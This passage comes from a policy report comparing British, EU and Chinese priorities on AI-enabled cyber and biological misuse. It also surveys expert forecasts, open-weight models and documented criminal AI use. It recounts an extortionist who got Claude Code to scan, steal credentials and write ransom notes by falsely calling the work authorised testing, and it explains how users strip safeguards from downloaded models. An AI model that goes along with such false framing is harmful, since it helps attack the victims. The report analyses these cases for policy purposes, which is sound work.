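If Horne's figure of 75% for hostile states is right, criminals, activists and everyone else account for at most a quarter of the attacks on British infrastructure, so these warnings are limited evidence about non-state actors. Their share of attacks on ordinary companies may be much larger. The NCSC's warnings also don't show that Britain ranks cyber above biology, because the agency was set up to deal with cyberattacks and would warn about them whichever threat Britain ranked higher.

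### Britain's staff, rules and money

Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, covers both threats. When ministers changed its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, they listed its concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Its May 2025 research agenda includes separate work on cyber misuse, "dual-use science" (mainly biology and chemistry) and criminal misuse. It also covers autonomous systems, AI's influence on people, society's resilience to AI, and remedies such as safeguards and ways to control models that may not follow instructions.

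The list of research subjects shows that British testers examine the same models for both biology and hacking, unlike testers under the American executive order. It doesn't rank the subjects or give headcounts. The British testers cannot block a model's release.

Britain's binding rules are further along for cyber threats than for biological ones. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend security duties to data centres and to companies that run other organisations' computer systems. The bill had reached its report stage in the House of Commons in May 2026, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. POST also notes that the NCSC classed 204 of the 429 incidents in its 2025 review as nationally significant, which gave ministers many recent cases to cite. On biology, the government's October 2024 guidance on screening synthetic DNA orders was voluntary.

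British ministers mention biological threats less often than hacking, but Defence Online reports spending of £1.83 billion on biosecurity centres and about £1 billion on pandemic preparedness. This is weak evidence that Britain considers bioterrorism the greater threat, because the money also pays for defence against natural outbreaks.

### The EU's four specified risks

The EU has written its priorities into rules for AI companies. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how to meet those duties. According to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025), independent experts wrote the code, the European AI Office published it on 10 July 2025, and signing is voluntary. Companies that don't sign must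 still comply with the Act and show by other means that they do.

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that a signatory must always assess. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the relevant chapter, defines them roughly as follows:

- CBRN covers help towards attacks or accidents with these weapons, either by making them possible for more people or by making them more destructive.
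- Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence covers help with large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation means using a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or of powerful decision-makers.

The CBRN and cyber definitions use almost the same test. The test is whether the model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious people or significantly increases the harm they can do. This is close to the idea of uplift, and it applies to a lone attacker as much as to a government. The cyber definition is narrower in that it concerns large-scale and sophisticated attacks, so a model that helped thousands of petty criminals write better phishing messages might not meet it.

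For each of the four risks, a company first describes how the harm could come about, such as which steps towards a weapon the model might make easier. It then tests the model, reviews outside research, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. It compares the result with limits it set in advance, in the form of tiers usually defined by what a model can do. At least one tier must describe a level that the company's models haven't reached. If the risk is too high, the company has to add safeguards, restrict access or hold the model back, and then assess the risk again. It writes all this up in a report for the AI Office.

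Under this system, a model fails if any one risk is unacceptable, so excellent protection against hacking requests can't make up for an unacceptable biological risk. The American order, by contrast, tests only for hacking. The code would not cover most biological design tools either, because they are specialised and its rules apply only to general-purpose models.

The code does not rank the four risks against one another, although it lists CBRN first. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes all four as needing more attention than the wider range of harms to health, safety, fundamental rights and society that companies must also consider. When the European Commission announced the code, it gave chemical or biological weapons and loss of control as examples of systemic risk, but not cyberattacks, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The choice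 of examples suggests what officials expected the public to find alarming in July 2025, nine months before Mythos, but it creates no duty to treat biological risks as more urgent.

A company has two days to report that its model has led to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP. The code allows ten days after a death. A company would therefore have to tell the AI Office about a cyberattack on a power grid sooner than about a fatal poisoning. The deadlines probably reflect how fast officials need the information more than how bad the harm is, even though they resemble a ranking. Early warning helps other operators protect their own systems, as it does for the banks in the American scheme.

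In practice, the order of the threats depends on the companies, because each sets its own tiers. Two signatories could test for the same four risks and set very different limits. The AI Office can challenge those limits, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. This power is stronger than any the British or American testers have, but its effect depends on whether the AI Office has enough specialists to dispute a company's judgments about pathogens.

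### Europol's view from police work

Europol, the EU's police agency, bases its threat assessments on crimes that have already happened. Its Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment of June 2025 is about the trade in stolen data, such as passwords and personal details, which criminals use for fraud, extortion and further break-ins. It describes AI as making this trade more efficient, chiefly by helping criminals write convincing messages in many languages. Europol's broader assessment of organised crime, from March 2025, lists cyberattacks and online fraud among its main threats, along with child sexual exploitation, migrant smuggling, and drug and firearms trafficking. It doesn't rank these threats, and biological attack isn't among them.

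Europol covers terrorism in a separate report. The 2025 edition counted 58 completed, failed or foiled attacks in the EU during 2024, and 449 arrests. It described suspects as increasingly young and often radicalised online. Europol's main concern about AI there was propaganda, which supporters of terrorist groups can now produce quickly and in more languages.

Europol's reports make cyber threats look far more serious than biological ones, while the code gives no reason to put either first. Part of the difference is that Europol counts cases from police records, so its reports are mostly about fraud and extortion and hardly mention weapons nobody has used. The code's experts were asked about large-scale harm from future models.

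### China's safety framework

China's closest equivalent to the European code is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a set of non-binding guidelines. The country's cybersecurity standards committee and internet emergency centre released it in September 2025 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China. It sorts risks into those that arise inside the technology, those that come from its use, and wider effects on society, such as job losses.

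The framework covers all three dangers. It warns that models learn from large collections of text that include basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Extremists or terrorists could use that knowledge, and existing controls on the weapons could fail. The framework also warns that AI can automate cyberattacks and make them easier for people with little skill. Finally, it says an AI system could escape human control, and adds preventing this to its guiding principles.

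In English translation, the framework uses "loss of control" for two different dangers, which can confuse readers. One is its weapons risk, described as a loss of control over weapons knowledge and capabilities. This refers to information reaching the wrong people, which this report counts as misuse.

The framework lists these dangers without ranking them. It does propose grading AI systems by risk, based on where a system is used, how capable it is and how widely people use it. A widely used hospital model would rank above a small company's chatbot, but the grades don't compare the threat from hackers with the threat from pathogens.

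Chinese leader Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in July 2026, and the chair's statement addressed the abuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and criminal networks. The statement puts non-state misuse on China's diplomatic agenda. Like the American wording two months earlier, it names attackers but no weapon, so it does not rank cyber threats against biological ones.

### What Beijing puts first

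Chinese officials are much clearer that political security matters more than either the cyber or the biological threat. It is the fundamental task under Xi's doctrine of national security, which a government white paper restated in May 2025. In practice, political security means protecting the Communist Party's leadership and the socialist system. Social stability follows closely from political security.

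China's binding rules for chatbots reflect this order. Since 2023, generative AI services offered to the public have had to uphold "core socialist values", and those able to shape public opinion have needed a security assessment. A technical standard from February 2024, later turned into a national standard, lists 31 risks to test for. The first group includes inciting the overthrow of the state, separatism, and the promotion of terrorism. Companies need at least 200 blocked keywords for each risk in that group, but only 100 for each kind of discrimination. The list has no separate entry for help with biological weapons or hacking.

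China's AI rules probably contain the firmest ranking of the three governments', and it concerns what a model may say. The content filters may still help prevent misuse, since a company that already checks every answer for forbidden political content can add weapons to the list with little extra work. Other Chinese laws cover the misuse itself. The Biosecurity Law of 2021, for instance, deals with bioterrorism and biological weapons as well as epidemics and laboratory safety.

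Dependence on American technology is the other concern that competes with misuse. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, that China must become self-reliant in AI and overcome its weaknesses in advanced chips and basic software. Open-weight models serve that goal because developers around the world adopt and build on them, but they are also the hardest models to protect against misuse. A government that ranked either biological terrorism or criminal hacking first might slow such releases, whereas China has mostly encouraged them.

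### The three governments compared

| Source of the priorities | Threats named | Does it rank cyber against biological attack? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: National Risk Register | Cyberattack and CBRN attack; AI as a chronic risk | Partly: cyber is more likely than the bigger CBRN attacks, which do more harm. Biology has no public score of its own | Planning for emergencies; separate testing of AI models for both threats |
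| EU: code of practice | CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation | No, **unranked list** | Signatories must assess all four and keep each at an acceptable level |
| EU: Europol's 2025 organised crime assessment | Cyberattacks, online fraud and other organised crime | No, **unranked list** without biological attack | Guides police priorities |
| China: Governance Framework 2.0 | CBRN and missile knowledge, cyberattack, loss of control | No, **unranked list** | Voluntary guidance; the binding chatbot rules put political content first |

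## How do researchers rank the threats, and which risk factors do they fear most?

Few researchers have ranked cyber misuse against biological misuse. Most specialise in one, and broad surveys tend to put both in a single category. Researchers largely agree that criminals already use AI for hacking. Their estimates of the biological risk differ by a factor of a hundred or more, so it could rank above or below the cyber risk depending on which estimate is used.

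### What the International AI Safety Report concludes

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues discuss cyberattacks and biological weapons in adjoining sections without ranking them, but they explain how sure they are about each.

They find "strong evidence" that criminal groups and state-backed attackers use AI in their cyber operations. They are unsure whether AI has made attacks more frequent or more severe overall, because better detection would also raise the number of recorded attacks. They think AI very likely contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfake fraud, but was probably a secondary cause of the growth in data theft and malware.

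Researchers are confident about AI models' knowledge of biology but much less confident about how it affects the real risk of an attack. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make a biological weapon, which is weaker than having evidence that they would. Bengio and colleagues describe "substantial uncertainty" about the effect on real risk, since an attacker still needs equipment, regulated materials and the ability to carry out complex procedures.

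This gap in the evidence will be hard to close. Work on a real weapon could break national laws or international treaties, so uplift studies test harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Governments also classify much of the relevant data, whereas hacking leaves victims and server logs that investigators can study.

Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025, and some of it is now out of date. They knew of no real attack that an AI system had carried out from start to finish, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about seven months later. Warnings about biology have also become stronger. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August 2026, warns that a major AI-enabled biological attack "may be possible within months or years". The phrase "may be possible" is hard to interpret because it could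 describe a 1% chance or a 50% chance.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has tried to quantify the biological risk. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, along with 22 generalists chosen for their strong results in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the question as the likelihood of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. Participants then answered it again for thirteen hypothetical levels of AI ability.

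The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests the ability to fix failed experiments. The generalists gave similar answers. Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio ran the comparison and found that o3 had already reached it by April 2025.

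The experts thought safeguards could undo most of the increase. If AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, the median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals) and the law made DNA suppliers screen their customers and orders. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the AI measures also required frontier models to be proprietary, with closed weights. Developers still release capable open-weight models, and the new American screening policy covers only federally funded buyers, so the 0.4% estimate depends on much stricter rules than those in force.

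A follow-up survey suggests that forecasters do not put the risk at 1.5%, even though AI has now passed the test. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts after o3 had matched the virologists. Their median estimate was again 0.3%, even though the question now also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two surveys used different panels, so the comparison is imperfect.

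They then learned that mid-2025 models had given novices no significant help in a laboratory trial. Among the 65 who answered a second time, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of the novices with AI succeeded, against 5% of those without it. That result would raise their median to 0.7%.

Forecasters disagreed widely around these medians. In the follow-up, a quarter put the risk at 0.005% or lower and another quarter put it at 1% or higher, a 200-fold range. Specialist knowledge did not clearly improve the forecasts, though the comparison is noisy because it includes only 17 virologists. Before the trial ended, the median virologist predicted that 40% of the novices with AI would succeed and the median superforecaster predicted 16%; the actual figure was 5%. The risk question also counts laboratory accidents as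 "human-caused" and does not separate governments from private groups, so the risk from non-state actors alone must be lower than the total.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the risk from lone attackers separately. If AI raised the share of science and engineering graduates who can synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The paper equates this with 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion in harm.

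That figure allows a rough comparison with cyber. Dividing the extra harm by the extra probability gives about 1.4 million deaths and $12 trillion in harm per epidemic. Anterola and colleagues' illustrative estimate was that AI would add $68 billion a year in cyber harm. To match that, AI would have to raise the yearly chance of such an epidemic by about 0.6 percentage points. The 2025 panel's increase, from 0.3% to 1.5%, is twice that. The follow-up panel's increase, from 0.3% to 0.7%, is too small, and so far the trial evidence has led forecasters to lower their estimates. All of these inputs are uncertain, and the panels were asked about smaller epidemics too. Still, the ranking by expected harm depends mostly on how much AI helps people in a laboratory, which is disputed.

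### Surveys that score many risks

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to score 24 AI risks. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The experts rated severity from 1 to 5 and estimated the chance of a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

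"Weapons and cyberattacks" tied for the highest severity score, at 3.49. The experts gave it a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies carried on as usual, and a 12% chance if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. Experts also named it among their top three concerns more often than any other risk, though only 27% did so.

The category covers malware, biological weapons and autonomous weapons, regardless of who uses them. "Dangerous capabilities", which had the same severity score, also combines hacking with weapons design. The scores therefore don't show whether the experts fear cyber or biological threats more.

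The financial threshold probably gives more weight to cyber. Anterola and colleagues put the world's existing cyber damage at about $500 billion a year, so a few bad months of AI-assisted crime could cause over $100 billion in damage without killing anyone. The epidemic forecasts support this, since a risk of 0.3% a year comes to about 1.5% over five years, far below 21%. If both panels are roughly right, most of the 21% must come from cyber losses or weapons in the hands of states, but the panels may also disagree. Saeri and colleagues caution that their percentages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

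The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a Chinese-led report with foreign contributors, sorts risks by urgency and potential consequences. It lists misuse and crime among the most pressing current problems, with strong evidence of cyberattacks and fraud. It discusses AI-assisted pathogen design alongside catastrophic risks, for which it finds few real incidents but potentially severe consequences. The report recommends quick containment for frequent, local harms, and tests and safeguards before a model's release for harms that could be widespread and irreversible. A government that followed this advice would work on cyber and biological threats at the same time with different tools, and would need to rank them only when they competed for the same staff or money.

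A better survey would ask the same people about both threats, but they would be hard to recruit. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) pointed to a shortage of experts who understand both AI development and the fields it might endanger. Some wanted to test whether language models could stand in for experts. But groups of human experts already disagree, so researchers have no settled answer to compare with the models' answers.

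### Qi Haotian's five dimensions

Qi Haotian starts from the features that make misuse dangerous in any field, and lists five:

- how much AI adds to the attacker's existing skill
- how far automation increases the speed and scale of the harm
- how hard it is to identify the attacker
- whether AI is combined with another sensitive field, such as biology, chemistry or autonomous weapons
- whether there are gaps in ordinary governance, such as weak police cooperation across borders

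Qi doesn't score particular attacks. The table applies the list to two invented ones. In the first, a criminal gang uses AI agents to lock the records of many hospitals and demand payment. In the second, a small group with some scientific training uses AI to help it make and release a contagious pathogen.

| Dimension | Gang attacks hospitals | Group releases a pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Added skill | Moderate: the gang can already break into networks | Possibly large, but experts dispute it |
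| Speed and scale | High: agents can attack many hospitals at once | Slow to prepare; the disease then spreads by itself |
| Identifying the attacker | Hard: the gang can hide behind computers in other countries | Hard: investigators must first work out that the outbreak was deliberate |
| Sensitive field | Health care, through its computers | Biology, directly |
| Governance gaps | Countries that shelter hackers; hospitals with few security staff | Suppliers that don't screen orders; poorly supervised laboratories |

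Qi argues that systemic danger comes more from the combination of these dimensions than from any one of them. A biological design tool is most dangerous where laboratory oversight is weak, materials cross borders easily and practical know-how circulates online. Deepfakes do limited harm on their own but can destabilise a fragile country as part of a coordinated campaign. On this view, a government can reduce the danger without making the model less capable. Screening DNA orders, for example, would hinder the group in the second scenario whatever information it got from its chatbot. The 2025 forecasts are consistent with this view, since the experts cut their estimates sharply when they assumed both screening and safeguards.

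The idea is harder to use for ranking because Qi gives no weights and both scenarios involve all five dimensions to some degree. The list also omits contagion, the feature that worries biosecurity specialists most. Qi's second dimension covers automation and parallel operation, which describes hacking well, but a virus spreads from person to person without a computer. Adding contagion to the list would probably move the second scenario up.

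Chan also warns that, because attackers are hard to identify, a private group could make its attack look as if it came from another country. Governments might then retaliate against each other over an attack neither had carried out. A cyberattack seems easier to disguise this way than a biological attack, and the victim may have only hours to decide how to respond.

### Open weights and safety arbitrage

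Misuse safeguards fail if attackers can easily switch to even one AI company that will help them. Chan uses the term "safety arbitrage" for seeking out the least restrictive AI system in either the United States or China. Zheng Lefeng makes a similar point about "security arbitrage" and concludes that an agreement between those two countries alone would leave gaps elsewhere.

Open-weight models make the problem worse because attackers can remove the safeguards themselves. Bengio and colleagues describe how users can retrain a downloaded model on harmful examples or delete the code that blocks harmful requests, then run it offline, where no company sees what they ask. An open model can also help attackers find weaknesses in similar closed ones. By the end of 2025, the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks, and the gap may have narrowed since.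 Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, recalls Silicon Valley's shock at how close Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came to American frontier models. Restrictions on a closed model therefore delay attackers, perhaps by a year or less.

Safeguards on biological design tools are weaker still. Bengio and colleagues cite one study that found only 3% of 375 such tools had any safeguards. Another rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. An attacker could easily find an unprotected tool, although using it well may still take expertise.

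Defenders use open models too. A hospital or a bank can run one on its own computers without sending confidential data to another company. Researchers with little money can test open models for flaws, and developers in poorer countries can adapt them to local languages and needs. Xiao mentions that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai reportedly helped contain the Hugging Face incident. Safeguards on closed models can also hinder defenders, because a request to find a flaw in a program looks much the same whether the person plans to fix the flaw or exploit it.

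This reply is stronger for cyber than for biology. A defender who finds a software flaw with an open model can often fix it within days. Open biological models help people develop vaccines and treatments, but those take much longer to reach patients. Even in cyber, defenders may be slower to benefit than attackers. Bengio and colleagues note that operators of critical systems hesitate to adopt AI tools that lack standard quality checks, while criminals can use whatever works.

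Even if each new open model adds little risk, small increases can add up to a large one. Removing dangerous material from the training data is a partial remedy. In research that Bengio and colleagues cite, this filtering was ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added afterwards, though it may also remove useful knowledge. Filtering seems better suited to biology than to hacking, because a model that can write good software has already learned much of what a hacker needs.

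### Which threat comes first?

The case for ranking biological threats above cyber ones rests on how much harm a single successful attack could do. A contagious disease can keep spreading without further action by the attacker, and it can't be undone the way a company can restore its files from a backup. Bengio and colleagues suggest protections such as antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, cleaner indoor air and better disease surveillance. Most of these would take years to put in place, so a government that waited for clear evidence of AI-assisted attacks would have too little time to prepare. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that current models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

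People who put cyber first can point to harm that is already happening. Criminals make money from cyberattacks, so there is little doubt about their intent, and they can reuse one tool against thousands of victims. Underground markets already sell AI hacking tools to people with little skill. The World Internet Conference cites a count of AI incidents and hazards in the media by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The count rose from about 2,700 in 2024 to 4,600 in 2025, and passed 4,600 again in the first eight months of 2026. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the count includes deepfakes and disputed automated decisions as well as hacking, and partly tracks how much journalists write about AI. A better argument for putting cyber first is that governments can see whether their cyber defences work and change them if they don't, whereas they may only learn whether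 their biological defences work after an outbreak.

The sceptics doubt that a lack of information holds most non-state attackers back. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, argued that anyone who claims AI raises biological risk needs a sound account of how it would do so and a reliable way to test that account. An attacker with written instructions must also want mass death, obtain the materials, and succeed at laboratory work that often goes wrong even for trained people. Very few people want to kill on that scale, and most violent extremists choose simpler weapons.

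The virology test is the best evidence against the sceptics, because it covers fixing failed experiments, a practical skill they expected AI to lack. But giving good advice on an experiment is easier than getting a novice to carry it out, and the laboratory trial suggests the difference was still large in mid-2025. The argument about intent is less reassuring for biology than for most crimes, since one capable person could be enough.

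The need for hands-on skill is a much weaker barrier to hacking, because an AI agent can do most of the work itself. Someone who accepts the sceptical view should therefore still worry about cyber threats, and would probably rank them first. Newer laboratory trials could change that ranking. The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' follow-up expected 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. A result several times higher would remove much of the sceptics' case.

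## What have criminals and terrorists actually done with AI?

Criminals have used AI to break into hundreds of organisations, steal data and demand money. No public case shows a criminal or terrorist using AI in a biological or chemical attack. Most of the violent plots in which suspects are known to have used a chatbot involved explosives. Almost all reports of the cyber cases come from AI and security companies, which see only part of the activity.

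### One extortionist, 17 victims

In the summer of 2025, a criminal used Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs, to steal data and threaten to publish it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) estimates that the campaign may have hit at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

The criminal gave Claude a file of standing instructions that falsely described the work as authorised security testing. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems to find vulnerable ones, helped collect passwords inside the victims' networks, and disguised malicious programs as Microsoft tools. It then sorted the stolen files, worked out how much to demand based on each victim's finances, and wrote the ransom notes. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000.

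A skilled hacker could have done all of this by hand, but more slowly. Anthropic concludes that one person with AI can now have the impact of a criminal team. AI may have given this person a team's speed, but the instruction file also contained detailed attack methods, which suggests that they already knew how to hack. The same report describes people with few technical skills using AI to develop ransomware, which is better evidence that AI can replace training. Anthropic doesn't name the 17 organisations or say whether any of them paid.

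### The PaperCut break-ins

The best-documented case of 2026 involved PaperCut, a program that manages printers in schools and offices. Its maker issued emergency patches on 27 August for flaws that attackers were already exploiting, according to SC Media. Four days later, a likely Russian-speaking attacker targeted organisations that had not yet installed the patches. GreyNoise, a security company that runs decoy systems to attract hackers, observed the campaign.

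The attacker used AI to compare the patched and unpatched versions of PaperCut, find what the patch had fixed, and write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw). After testing it in a private lab, the attacker sent hundreds of AI agents against real servers. The first break-in came less than four hours after the attacker began work on the exploit. *AI-Orchestrated PaperCut Attack Compromises 440 Servers Across 48 Countries* (Ticong, 2026) reports that 204 of the 440 compromised systems belonged to educational organisations.

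Hackers have long studied patches to find the flaws they fix, and ransomware gangs exploited an earlier PaperCut flaw in 2023 without AI agents. The agents therefore mainly made the attack faster, which matters because many organisations take days or weeks to install a patch. The 440 figure counts the systems the attacker entered and doesn't measure how much data or money the victims lost.

This case is better supported than most because a second company confirmed it from different evidence. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* draws on files that the attacker left in an exposed folder, including the scanning tools and records of the project's progress. The files and the use of Russian don't establish whether the attacker was a criminal or worked for a government.

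### Other criminal break-ins

In its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group described what it believed was the first AI-built exploit for a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Several prominent criminals had planned to use it against many targets at once. The exploit bypassed the second login check in a popular administration tool, but the attacker still needed a valid password.

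Google inferred that the criminals had used AI because the exploit's code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. The exploit targeted a mistake in the program's logic, a type of flaw that ordinary scanning tools often miss but a human expert could find. There is no known harm. Google thinks its discovery may have stopped the attack, while SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' own errors probably interfered with it.

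By November, Google had found a tool called exploit_agent that automated the whole process, from studying a patch to attacking computers that lacked it. The server running it also held stolen data. The tool's operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, but Google didn't disclose how many organisations the tool had successfully attacked (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*).

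Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic is the only source cited here for the four cases below.

| Actor | What AI did | What the actor could do without it | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft group | Helped find exposed passwords and keys, break into systems and copy data | The group already carried out large thefts, but more slowly | Over a terabyte stolen from one technology provider; data from about 200 customers of another company |
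| One French-speaking hacktivist | Helped write exploits, search victims' systems and build a site exposing people's personal data | Anthropic thinks a similar campaign would have needed many skilled people | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets; about 140,000 records taken from one, including political opinions |
| A Russian-speaking extortionist | Ran parallel attacks, including on about 30 AI companies in four days | The actor had already broken into hotel booking and financial platforms | 26 gigabytes stolen from one victim; $1.5–2.5 million sought |
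| A China-based dating app studio | Posed as more than 4,700 people in chats | It would have needed far more paid staff | At least 25,000 people deceived in two weeks; financial losses unknown |

The hacktivist case best supports the view that AI can replace a team, since the other three actors were already organised businesses or experienced criminals. Even in the hacktivist case, the comparison rests on Anthropic's judgement, because nobody watched the same person attempt the campaign without AI.

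Security companies have found similar groups. Cisco Talos describes UAT-10147, a Chinese-speaking cybercrime group that uses AI agents after breaking into web servers. Its targets include government, media, technology and gaming organisations, according to ReversingLabs. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* describes an automated campaign that broke in through an AI development tool and extorted database owners.

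Police have established fewer cases. In February 2025, Tokyo police arrested three boys aged 14 to 16 on suspicion of using stolen passwords to open mobile phone accounts, which they then sold. Police said the boys had used ChatGPT to improve the program that opened the accounts. The crime was small, but investigators could question the suspects and examine their computers, which a company reading chat logs can't do.

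Most of these attacks used familiar methods. Anthropic found that AI had mainly reduced the effort they took, so criminals could attack targets that were not worth it before. People still chose the targets and decided how to make money. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step, so the most automated attack is not necessarily the most harmful.

### State hackers counted as criminals

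Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the most famous AI-assisted hacking campaign, which the company detected in mid-September 2025, to a Chinese state-sponsored group, so the case doesn't belong in a record of what criminals and terrorists have done. Its success doesn't show that a criminal without a state's resources and protection from arrest could do the same. People often cite it as proof of what criminals can do with AI because it was an early public example of AI agents carrying out much of an attack.

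Company reports make it easy to confuse state and non-state actors. Anthropic describes spies, extortionists and activists in the same chapter and gives them similar code names. Its 2026 report covers a hacktivist alongside a Russian espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organisations, stole data from drone manufacturers and took over Ukrainian officials' WhatsApp accounts.

Some operators are also hard to classify as state or non-state. Anthropic identified two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group as computing undergraduates. One had been an intern at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. Anthropic doesn't establish that they worked for the government, though the group collected material matching state intelligence priorities.

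Anthropic argues that AI has given criminals and states the same advanced capabilities, so the main difference between them is now intent. Craig Costello, a computer scientist quoted in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), thinks states are still better at long, carefully targeted operations. Anthropic's own cases fit Costello's view better. The Russian group reached some targets by breaking into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, then sending guests to pages that delivered spyware. None of the criminals in the table ran an operation that required as much patience.

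The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in doesn't belong here either, because it wasn't misuse.

### Has ransomware increased?

AI does not appear to have already made digital extortion far more profitable, because ransom payments have fallen. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that ransomware victims paid about $1.25 billion in 2023 and about $820 million in 2025. However, the number of victims that gangs claimed to have attacked rose by about 50% between 2024 and 2025.

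More attacks and less money would make sense if AI had made it cheaper to attack small companies, which can't pay much. There are other plausible explanations:

- Police disrupted the large LockBit gang in 2024, and some of its members moved to smaller groups with smaller targets.
- More victims had good backups or refused to pay.
- Gangs sometimes exaggerate or repeat claims on the websites where they name victims.

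The timing also fits poorly with an AI explanation. Criminals seem to have begun using capable agents widely only around mid-2025, so they could have affected at most about half of that year's total with them. No full-year figure for 2026 exists yet.

Ransomware totals may also miss much of the change, because some counts exclude extortion based on threats to leak stolen data. The 2025 extortionist made such threats without ever locking the victims' files, and the ShinyHunters affiliates also threatened leaks. So far, the totals don't clearly show that AI has increased ransomware losses, but a moderate increase would be hard to detect in them.

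### Aum Shinrikyo and the baseline for biology

A useful baseline for biological and chemical attacks is what a determined group achieved before AI. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had tens of thousands of followers and hundreds of millions of dollars, and it recruited trained scientists. In the early 1990s it tried several times to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax around Tokyo but caused no known deaths. The anthrax it sprayed from a building in 1993 was a harmless strain used in animal vaccines.

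The cult had more success with chemical weapons. Its members released the nerve agent sarin on crowded Tokyo subway trains on 20 March 1995, killing 13 people. The cult had money and expertise that few terrorist groups have, but it killed far fewer people than it wanted to.

A modern chatbot might have caught some of Aum's scientific mistakes, but it could not have supplied a dangerous strain or done the laboratory work, and better advice might not have fixed the problems caused by haste and secrecy. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a researcher at a US government laboratory, acted alone in sending the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States. Ivins lacked Aum's followers and money, but he had expert knowledge and access to dangerous material. AI could help an outsider gain the knowledge more easily than the access.

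Later groups also struggled with chemical and biological weapons. Al-Qaeda in Iraq added chlorine to bombs in 2006 and 2007, but only the blasts killed people, according to the CIA officer who led operations against the network. The Islamic State made only weak mustard gas, even when it governed millions of people and had about 30,000 fighters. Several would-be attackers tried to make the poison ricin, including a doctor whom Indian police arrested in 2025, but none of them used it. Most extremists choose simpler weapons, partly because those weapons can kill many people. In Orlando in 2016, a single gunman killed 49.

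### Violent plots that involved AI

The clearest official evidence of AI use comes from two American bombings in 2025. On New Year's Day, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army special forces soldier, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in Las Vegas. He died from a self-inflicted gunshot, and the explosion injured seven people. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives while planning the attack. He already had military training, so the chatbot may have helped him little.

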